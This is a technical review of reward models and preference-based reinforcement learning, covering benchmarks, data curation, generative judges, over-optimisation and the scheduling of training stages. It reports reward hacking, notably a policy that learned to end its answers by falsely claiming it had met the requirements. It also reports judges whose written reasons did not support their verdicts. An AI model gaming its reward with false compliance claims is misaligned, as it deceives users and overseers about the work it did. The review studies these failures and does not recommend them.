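RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, separates substance from style. Its chat questions pair a correct answer with a copy containing a planted error, and each answer comes in a short version, a long version, and a long version with headings and lists. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used it to compare two scalar models built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on their English comparisons and the other on their multilingual ones.

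| Correct answer is short; wrong answer is | English labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

People supplied both sets of labels, so replacing an AI judge with human annotators does not remove the bias towards length. Some older reward models are worse. Skywork's previous 27-billion-parameter model was right 88.9% of the time when style favoured the correct answer and 42.1% when it favoured the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

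The order of the answers had almost no effect on NVIDIA's annotators. Their average rating was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, and Wang and colleagues describe this position bias as small compared with that of AI judges. Shuffling the answers, as DeepSeek did, turns an AI judge's position bias into noise but does not remove it. Shuffling also cannot fix GPT-4's tendency to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

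The common benchmarks are much less informative about whether reward models favour agreeable answers. RewardBench, RM-Bench and the newer RewardBench 2 report results by subject, difficulty or safety, but none has a separate score for resisting answers that tell users what they want to hear. A reward model could do well on all three and still rate flattering answers above accurate ones if few test pairs compare the two.

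### Large datasets and curated ones

Skywork, a Chinese AI company, began with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, it processed about a million of them in eight rounds. In each round, the company trained a reward model, tested it on pairs that people had checked, and looked for new pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide.

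The search fetched more pairs where the reward model was wrong or uncertain. For every mistake, it fetched up to eight similar pairs. If the reward model was right and gave the better answer a probability *p*, the search fetched 8(1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up. For example, a correct prediction with a probability of 0.9 led to one new pair, and one with 0.55 led to four.

The second stage used no further human labour. Skywork kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the pair's existing label. Otherwise, it used language models to judge the pair. It also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. About 26 million pairs remained.

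Trained on these 26 million pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The score depended on more than the data, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same pairs averaged only 79.3.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork also compared curated and uncurated data, using an early collection of 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model. Adding more curated pairs kept improving it, and 290,000 of them were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Adding back the rejected pairs with their labels reversed helped further. Many of the public labels were probably wrong, since reversing them should have done little if the rejected pairs had mostly been close calls.

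The filtering removes labels that several models classify as mistaken, and some of those will reflect honest minority tastes. These benchmarks would not detect that loss. Even without filtering, a single score would have hidden most of the disagreement, as the theory of aggregation predicts.

Results from NVIDIA's much smaller dataset show that extra labels can make a reward model worse. A model trained on its 8,063 multilingual comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, while one trained on the whole dataset scored 78.5%. The likely reason is that the English labels favor longer responses. On RM-Bench's code questions, a model trained only on the code comparisons scored 65.5%, lower than the 68.5% scored by a model trained only on science and mathematics. NVIDIA had told its annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but RM-Bench tests only correctness, so the code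 labels may be good for training a helpful programming assistant and still lower this score.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used no annotators. They took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs. In an earlier test with 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, the model trained on StackExchange picked the answer that Chatbot Arena voters preferred 62.8% of the time, against 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 62.9%, which is surprising because most Arena users do not ask for mathematical proofs.

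The effect of scale depended on the test. Models of every size became steadily better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers as the data grew. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with a known answer. Results on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba attribute the lack of a trend partly to style, because their models became more neutral about length while some of the tests still favored longer answers.

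StackExchange is one site where people vote on answers to questions they often understand, whereas Skywork's public pairs came from dozens of sources, many with AI labels. This may explain why the StackExchange result seems to conflict with Skywork's finding that uncurated data is useless. Scale can also help somewhat with subjective preferences. Skywork's Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 65.3% on the Arena votes, and the one with 8 billion scored 70.6%.

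### How DeepSeek-GRM judges

The reward models described so far output a number and nothing else. DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, a year before DeepSeek-V4 used a generative reward model in its own training, works in words. Given a request and one or more answers, it does three things:

1. It writes principles for judging this particular request.
2. It criticises each answer in the light of those principles.
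3. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

Someone might ask how to explain compound interest to a ten-year-old. One answer describes a jar that gains sweets every week, and another gives the formula. The model could write that a good answer should be correct, suit the child's age and include an example, then criticise both answers and score them 8 and 6.

A preliminary test led the researchers to make the model write its own principles. When GPT-4o judged difficult chat pairs, its accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. Good principles therefore help, but a model does not reliably produce them without training.

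Training had two stages, both starting from preference data with known verdicts. In the first, *rejection sampling*, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote three judgements for each example. The researchers discarded judgements that picked the wrong answer, and dropped examples as too easy if all three judgements were right. For some examples, they told the model which answer was best before asking for a judgement. This kept hard examples in the data, but the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques. The researchers then trained Gemma 2, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, to imitate the remaining judgements, alongside about a million general instruction examples.

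The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the judge itself was the policy. It wrote four judgements per example, and a rule set the reward:

$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the best answer gets the highest score, with no tie}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For single answers to checkable questions, the score had to match a label of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The principles and critiques received no direct reward. DeepSeek needed a fairly strong KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.08) because the judge collapsed on some kinds of question with weaker ones.

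A judge that writes can produce a different judgement each time, so DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers repeatedly and add up the scores. A second reward model, a scalar one, can first estimate how likely each judgement is to be correct and remove the worse half. Four judgements of the compound-interest answers might look like this:

| Judgement | Jar of sweets | Formula | Estimated reliability |
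|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0.8 |

Adding all four judgements gives 29 to 25, while keeping only the first and last gives 16 to 11. Adding all four also means fewer answers tie, because the total can take any value from 4 to 40.

### DeepSeek-GRM against a scalar model

Liu and colleagues trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model on the same Gemma base, with compatible data and settings, so this is one of the fairer comparisons of the two forms. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second half of PPE tests questions with checkable answers. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, and its labels come mainly from GPT-4, with human verification.

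| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The scalar model's published RewardBench score of 81.7 may be a mistake, because its scores in the four categories average 87.1. Another scalar baseline, which compares answers in pairs, has a published score of 87.1 but category scores that average 81.7, so either the two models' totals or their category scores appear to have been swapped. If 87.1 is right, the scalar model's overall average becomes 70.0, and DeepSeek-GRM has no lead with a single judgement. With 32 filtered judgements, DeepSeek-GRM leads in either case.

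The results also varied sharply by task. The scalar model was better at predicting human votes and at checkable questions, even against 32 filtered judgements from the generative model. It was also slightly ahead on RMB's helpfulness pairs, scoring 83.0% against 80.5% for a single generative judgement. On harmlessness pairs, however, it scored 51.0%, close to guessing, against 76.1%. An ordinary generative judge on the same base scored 73.9%, so most of that advantage seems to come from judging in words rather than from the principles. These results give developers who use separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as DeepSeek did for R1, a reason to consider a different form for each.

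On checkable questions, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it could see the correct answer. This supports DeepSeek's view that it is much safer to have a language model compare an answer with a known correct one than to have it judge the answer unaided.

Repeated judging can also substitute for model size. With 32 judgements, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version with one judgement. However, the larger model had much less training as a judge, and none of it was reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative judges are far less efficient than scalar ones, which hinders their use in large training runs. NVIDIA's researchers put the difference at more than a hundredfold for a single judgement.

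NVIDIA tried a similar training method on its own data. Its best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for its best scalar model. The generative model did better on mathematics and code but worse on chat questions, where it scored 77.2% against the scalar model's 86.2%. The two were built on different base models because the method failed on the Llama model NVIDIA used for the scalar version and worked only on a model already trained to reason.

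### A scalar score that uses written reasoning

A reward model can also write its reasoning and then produce the score with a scalar output layer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, LatentRM. One network writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a score. A second network reads this text and computes its own score for each answer from its internal state just before the written score, which it does not use.

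The two networks train together towards one goal:

$$\max_{\theta,\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

Here *x* is the request with its answers, *z* is the written reasoning, *y* is the correct ranking, and θ and φ are the parameters of the writer and the scorer. The scorer is trained to give the correct ranking a high probability, and the writer gets more reward for reasoning that raises that probability. For example, the scorer might give the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 given one piece of reasoning and 0.6 given another. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −0.51. Relative to their average, the first piece gets about +0.20 and the second −0.20, so the writer becomes more likely to produce reasoning like the first.

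Lee and colleagues compared four designs using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same 43,201 training examples. One design, "separate goals", is a hybrid in which training rewards the writer for the scores it writes rather than for helping the scorer.

| Design | RM-Bench (%) | PPE, checkable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Hybrid, separate goals | 81.7 | 71.9 |
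| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

Combining reasoning with a scalar output clearly helped on checkable questions. The shared goal added much less, 1.1 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other, based on one training run per design. On examples similar to the training data, the plain scalar model ranked safety answers better than LatentRM, so written reasoning did not help everywhere.

When the written scores were higher for the wrong answer, LatentRM's scalar output was often still higher for the right one, so the reasoning evidently contained useful information that the written scores did not reflect. Unlike R1's scalar reward model, LatentRM has to write out its reasoning every time it scores, which loses most of a scalar model's speed.

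### Right verdicts for poor reasons

DeepSeek-GRM's training rewarded it for picking the right answer, regardless of the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Two papers from 2026, which share a lead author and much of their data, show how this kind of training can affect the reasoning.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that writes criteria, decides which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. Rewarding only the verdict raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, while its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had apparently learned to choose a winner first and fill in the criteria to match. For instance, it might correctly prefer the better of two travel itineraries but wrongly mark it as the cheaper one.

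The proposed remedy, STEP-GRM, adds a second model that is given the two answers and one criterion at a time, but not the judge's overall verdict. The judge receives extra reward when its decision on a criterion matches that model's. During training, good reference criteria also guide what the judge writes. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on individual criteria and to 76.7% on the overall verdict.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, measured the same problem differently. They counted correct verdicts that did not rest on the differences between the answers that mattered. Rewarding only the verdict raised this share from 10.8% to 22.5%, while accuracy barely moved, from 74.5% to 75.1%. Their alternative multiplies two rewards:

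$$R = R_{\text{verdict}}\times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

The judge's reward combines two scores. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and the second measures how much of a reference list of differences the judge found. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however plausible its reasons, and a correct verdict that identifies few of the differences gets little. The share of poorly supported verdicts fell to 4.6%, and accuracy rose to 77.7%.

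An AI model wrote the reference evidence for RIGHTDIFF from human-labelled pairs, and another organised human feedback into the references for STEP-GRM. The measured improvement therefore partly reflects agreement with an AI model's account of why people preferred an answer. Still, both experiments found that verdicts improved while reasons got worse, which weakens the claim that written judgements make a reward model easier to inspect. The justification a developer reads in a critique may have played no part in the decision.

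### What benchmark scores predict

Most of these comparisons rely on benchmarks in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. RewardBench was the standard one, but it is no longer a good test. The best models exceed 95%, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that accidental clues can give away the right answer, such as correct mathematics answers appearing in a box while incorrect ones follow a heading. GPT-4 also supplied some of the labels for difficult chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently bring better scores on other benchmarks.

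RewardBench 2 is harder. The reward model must pick the best of several answers, and on some questions the margins between its scores must also meet set requirements. The six categories are factuality, precise instructions (such as keeping to an exact format), mathematics, safety, focus and ties. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 for focus but only 66.2 for precise instructions, though no earlier model in the comparison had scored above 55.3 in that category.

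A reward model that scores higher on RewardBench 2 does not always predict people's preferences better. The earlier 70-billion-parameter model that Skywork used as a baseline scored 76.5 on it, while Skywork's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61.3. But the smallest model did slightly better on the Chatbot Arena votes, with 65.3% against 64.2%.

Predicting how well a reward model will train a policy is even harder. Benchmark answers come from a fixed collection of models, and Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can rank such answers well but still train a particular policy poorly. None of the experiments here tests whether a higher RewardBench 2 score leads to a better policy, so the benchmark is best used to rule out weak reward models.

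NVIDIA's results with RM-Bench give reason to doubt that a reward model with a higher benchmark score will train a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with three reward models. The multilingual one had the highest RM-Bench score, 82.4%, but produced the weakest policy, which scored 69.8 on Arena-Hard. The English one scored 79.9% and produced the strongest policy, at 87.0. An older reward model scored 70.7%, and its policy scored 80.7. The comparison isn't clean, because each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, and Arena-Hard relies on an AI judge that may rate long answers higher, as the English reward model does. A fair test of RewardBench 2 would keep the policy and prompts fixed, vary only the reward model, and have people compare the results.

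## Experiments on training reasoning models with preference rewards

During training, the policy generates new answers and shifts towards those that score well, including those the reward model overrates. A reward model that is accurate at the start of a run can therefore become misleading by the end.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. This let them plot the score a policy was optimising alongside the "true" score from the large model.

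In reinforcement learning, the true score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here *R* is the change in true score since training began, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log *d*, so quality peaks where the slope is zero:

$$\log d=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1$$

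The gain at that point is β*d*. For example, if α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the peak is at log *d* = 2, where *d* is about 7.4, the KL divergence is about 55, and the true score has risen by 2.2. If training continues until *d* is about 20, the true score falls back to its starting value, although the score from the small reward model may still be rising.

Stopping well before the peak still achieves most of the gain. At a *d* of 3, where the KL divergence is only 9, the gain is 1.7, or 77% of the maximum. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the start, so it acted much like stopping early. These results give some support to DeepSeek's decision to keep R1's preference training short.

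The fitted constants don't carry over to reasoning models, partly because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.01 per token totals 50 over a trace of 5,000 tokens, even if the final answer hardly changes. DeepSeek's chart of reward hacking can't be fitted to the law because it plots a programming benchmark against training steps.

More recently, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did use a reasoning model in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 and trained it against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. Its score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, rose from 50.4 to 58.7, while its accuracy on IF-Eval, which tests explicit instructions, fell from 57.1% to 56.1%. This is only weak evidence of over-optimisation, because the drop is small and accuracy on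 IFBench, another instruction-following test, rose from 13.4% to 17.9%.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, report a much clearer case, though in a model that is not a reasoning model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against Rubric-ARM, a generative reward model that writes a rubric and compares answers by reading them. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but its average fell from 77.0% to 73.8% on IF-Eval and from 51.7% to 39.3% on MulDimIF, both tests of instruction-following.

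The policy had learned to end its answers by claiming that it had met the requirements. Of its 541 answers on IF-Eval, 56 explicitly claimed compliance, compared with one for the original model. A judge that only reads the answer can accept such a claim without counting the words. Most of the gain on Arena-Hard was also superficial, shrinking from 9.1 points to 2.5 after correction for length and formatting.

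Long training on open-ended prompts does not always damage reasoning. Weng and colleagues trained two stronger models for about 800 steps on writing, instructions and decision support, using a reward that combined a rubric, an overall score and coded checks. Each step used 32 prompts with 16 answers per prompt, as in R1's earlier reinforcement learning, so the run was about twice as long as R1's preference stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 80.7% to 81.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 90.1% to 92.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The tests covered mathematics and science but not programming, where DeepSeek had seen the decline.

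### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

R1 learned to reason on checkable problems before it was trained with a preference reward. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used a preference reward to train the reasoning itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, the policy receives an ordinary chat request, writes a reasoning trace and then answers. A reward model trained on preferences scores the answer. For example, if someone asks for a week of vegetarian dinners, the policy could use the trace to list constraints and plan the shopping before it writes the menu. The reward model would score only the menu, as R1's helpfulness model does, so the reward would influence the plan only through the plan's effect on the menu.

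Bhaskar and colleagues made 40 training runs with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The main baseline was standard RLHF, in which the policy answers without writing a reasoning trace. Models that reasoned before answering scored 3 to 7 points higher than the baseline on three chat benchmarks, and 1 to 3 points higher on other tasks such as creative writing and general knowledge. The method also worked on base models with no supervised fine-tuning, as in R1-Zero. Trained on about 7,000 prompts, the Llama base model outperformed Meta's instruction-tuned version, which had gone through several stages of training on more than 25 million examples.

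A later comparison makes it less clear that the preference reward improves the reasoning itself. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same training data to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without reasoning traces, then trained both versions with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. On AlpacaEval, the version with traces rose from 27.4% to 33.2%, and the one without rose from 23.7% to 30.1%. The version with traces therefore led by 3.7 points before reinforcement learning and 3.1 points after it. With a better way of using a generative judge, described below, the lead grew to between 4.1 and 6.5 points, so the benefit of training the trace may depend on how good the reward is.

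Learning to reason about chat requests doesn't necessarily make a model good at mathematics. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used three mathematics benchmarks to test models trained with model-rewarded thinking. The Qwen model averaged 54.8% and the Llama model 5.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the Llama model solved 10.2%, while Llama models that had also been trained on mathematics solved more than 70%. Some answers could have been marked wrong because their format was unreadable, but the gap between the Qwen and Llama models is very large.

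### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

Comparisons of verifiable and preference rewards usually change the prompts as well as the reward, using mathematics problems for the first and chat requests for the second. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, using PPO with the same settings and no KL penalty. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or chat requests. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was not given the correct answer. Chat requests were used only with the reward model because they have no correct answer to check.

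| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
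| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference on the mathematics benchmarks (MATH500 and AIME) or on HumanEval, which tests short programming tasks, but both mattered on the two open-ended benchmarks. The reward model helped far more on chat requests than on mathematics problems, where good answers differ mainly in whether they are right.

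The chat result on MATH500 is surprising because only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model already recognises correct reasoning to some extent. Another possible explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning teaches a base model to behave like an assistant. Training on checked mathematics, with no preference signal, cut the share of the model's Arena-Hard answers that hit the length limit from 25.6% to 3.2% and raised its Arena-Hard score by almost 38 points.

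Yin and colleagues report that training mainly reduced reasoning errors on MATH500, from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and that format errors were rare from the start. But they counted degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors, so the drop doesn't rule out the second explanation.

Their test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used a model already trained to answer requests. Its MATH500 score rose only slightly, from 43.6% to 46.8% after training on mathematics with checked answers and to 47.2% after chat training. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 26.0% to 27.2% with checked mathematics and to 45.9% with chat and the reward model. The large gain in mathematics from chat prompts may therefore be limited to base models, but this instruction-tuned model still needed a preference reward to improve much on open-ended requests.

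Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which judged both open-ended benchmarks, is very similar to the training reward and could have inflated the scores. When Yin and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained policy still led, but its AlpacaEval lead over the policy trained on checked mathematics fell from 31.3 points to 13.0. No people judged the answers. Yin and colleagues repeated only one configuration with a second random seed, and most of its scores moved by up to 2.1 points, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

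These results suggest that preference rewards can contribute to reasoning, which weakens one reason to leave them until the end of training, as R1 did. They don't show that preference rewards could replace rewards based on checking answers. The policies wrote no long reasoning traces, and their answers were capped at 3,072 tokens during training. Checking answers also gave the best AIME score, 14.3%, which was still far below R1's.

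In this experiment, the AlpacaEval score reached 34.8%, 46.4% and 61.2% with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts. The gains had not levelled off, but larger sets also meant more updates, so the results don't separate the effect of data from that of training time. The longest run covered 61,440 answers. R1's 400 steps of preference training may have covered as many as 204,800, including answers to reasoning problems, so that stage was short only compared with the rest of R1's training.

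The longest run shows one possible sign of over-optimisation near its end. Between epochs 10 and 15, AlpacaEval rose from 45.1% to 61.2%, while accuracy on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, fell from 61.1% to 56.4%. This resembles DeepSeek's observation with Codeforces. But the policy trained on checked web questions also lost 2.5 points on MBPP over the same epochs, so the reward model may not be the cause.

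### The order of training and conflicts between domains

Yin and colleagues also trained in two stages. The model they trained on mathematics with checked answers and then on chat scored 83.2% on MATH500, the highest of their 4-billion-parameter models, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. The reverse order gave 80.4% and 80.2%. These results slightly favour R1's order. However, the model trained on mathematics first scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval, against 61.2% for the model trained only on chat.

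Cai and colleagues found the same effect with Qwen-2.5-7B. After training on mathematics, the model averaged 9.6 points lower on three chat benchmarks than when it trained only on chat. They attribute this to mathematics training lowering the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its word choices are. A less varied policy writes more similar answers to each chat request, so there are fewer differences for the preference reward to score. R1's return to the base model and its 800,000 supervised examples may have restored some variety before the last stage.

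Cai and colleagues used a check to reward mathematics answers and Skywork's reward model to reward chat answers, with about 8,000 prompts of each kind. The table gives their average scores for mathematics and chat. One of the chat tests, WildBench, allows negative scores.

| Training | Llama, mathematics | Llama, chat | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 38.3 |
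| Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both together | 34.1 | 23.4 | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Together, global surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Together, modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 60.0 | 50.6 |

Training on mathematics last erased most of what Llama had learned from the preference reward, but gave Qwen slightly better results on both measures. Cai and colleagues recommend this order, with chat first, because it keeps entropy high, but the Llama result is a strong reason not to treat it as a general rule.

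*Gradient surgery*, in the last two rows, deals with conflicts when the two kinds of data share a batch. Each domain produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would help that domain. If two gradients **g**₁ and **g**₂ point in partly opposite directions, their product **g**₁ · **g**₂ is negative, and the method removes the opposing part from each:

$$\mathbf{g}_1' = \mathbf{g}_1-\frac{\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_2\|^2}\,\mathbf{g}_2$$

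It adjusts **g**₂ in the same way and adds the results. In a model with two parameters, for example, training on mathematics might change the parameters by (2, 0) and training on chat by (−1, 1). Adding these changes gives (1, 1), which helps mathematics but does nothing for chat, because the two effects on chat cancel. Surgery turns the changes into (1, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 2) and help both.

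The global version applies the rule to the whole model at once. Modular Gradient Surgery, from Cai and colleagues, applies it separately to each component, such as the attention block of a particular layer, so a conflict in one component doesn't alter the update to the others.

Averaged over all tests, the modular version beat plain mixing by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Most of that gain came from surgery itself, since the global version trailed the modular one by only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. On Qwen, nearly all of the improvement in chat came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 26.2% to 59.3%, while the other two chat benchmarks rose by 1.2 and 3.5 points.

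Training on a mix of domains does not always create conflict between them. When Yin and colleagues trained on equal parts mathematics and chat and scored both with the reward model, MATH500 was 78.6%, against 78.8% for mathematics alone with the same reward. Using a check instead of the reward model on the mathematics half raised MATH500 to 81.0% but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0% to 46.5%. Some of the conflict may therefore come from combining two kinds of reward with different scales. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the scales closer.

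Adding preference rewards late protects their effects from later mathematics training, and keeping the stage brief gives conflicts less time to do harm. But earlier mathematics training can reduce the benefit of each preference step. If a developer can resolve the conflicts by surgery, or by training separate specialists as DeepSeek did for V4, the main remaining reason for a late and brief stage is to limit reward hacking.

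### The same policy trained on different rewards

A generative judge often ranks answers better than a scalar model, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. One way to get one is to have the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer and use its probability that the new answer is better as the reward. Wang and colleagues found that this wastes much of the judge's ability. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, its probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better answer and a much better one can receive almost the same reward.

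In *RRC*, short for ranking-based reward construction, the judge only picks winners. In one version, every answer in a group meets every other, and its reward is proportional to its number of wins. In the other, each answer meets a fixed set of "anchor" answers written by a reference policy. The researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 human comparisons, then trained the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy on each reward. These are the results with reasoning traces and 8-billion-parameter reward models:

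| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

Taking a majority of eight votes for each comparison raised the AlpacaEval score in the last row to 41.3%. The AlpacaEval column is the least independent, because Wang and colleagues used the same kind of test to choose which checkpoint to keep. They also report only one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The gains on MATH-500 are more reassuring because its answers are known.

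Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins preserves the size of the differences between answers, but this is doubtful for comparisons within a group. If a judge ranks four answers consistently, the answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and GRPO turns these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the answers are nearly identical or far apart. Anchors reflect the size of the differences better, because two similar answers will beat nearly the same anchors. However, they can require more comparisons. With eight answers per group and eight anchors, as used here, the anchor method needs 64 comparisons per prompt, against 28 for comparing every pair in the group.

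Weng and colleagues compared scalar and rubric rewards on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model described earlier, using the same prompts, settings and training budget for both. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt in advance. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judged the policy's answers, marking each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately gave each answer an overall score out of 10. Programs checked requirements such as word counts.

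| Reward | IF-Eval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork's scalar reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

On writing, the scalar model did about as well as any of the rubric rewards. GPT-4.1 judged the writing, and the table includes no human ratings. The scalar model was weaker on IF-Eval, where the programs brought the largest further improvement. This is partly because IF-Eval also uses programs to check lengths, keywords and formats, so the reward closely resembled the test. The margins of error in Weng and colleagues' results come from three runs, apparently of the evaluation and not of the training, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

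The full reward also reverses R1's schedule. The overall score, the part most like an ordinary preference reward, starts with the same weight as the rubric, and its weight falls to zero by step 800. Weng and colleagues reason that answers differ widely in general quality early in training and become harder to tell apart later, when specific criteria are more informative. They did not test other schedules, but their result shows that a broad preference score can be useful early in training and not only at the end.

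Liu and Wang's comparison shows that rubrics don't all train equally well. They used GRPO to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Rubric-ARM and on their own reward model, ReVeR, which scores each answer alone and can run Python code to check a requirement. The original model averaged 53.9 on tests of instruction following and chat. The two policies trained on versions of ReVeR reached 56.6 and 57.4. The policy trained on Rubric-ARM was the only one that got worse, falling to 51.8, even though Rubric-ARM was the most accurate of the earlier rubric models on preference benchmarks.

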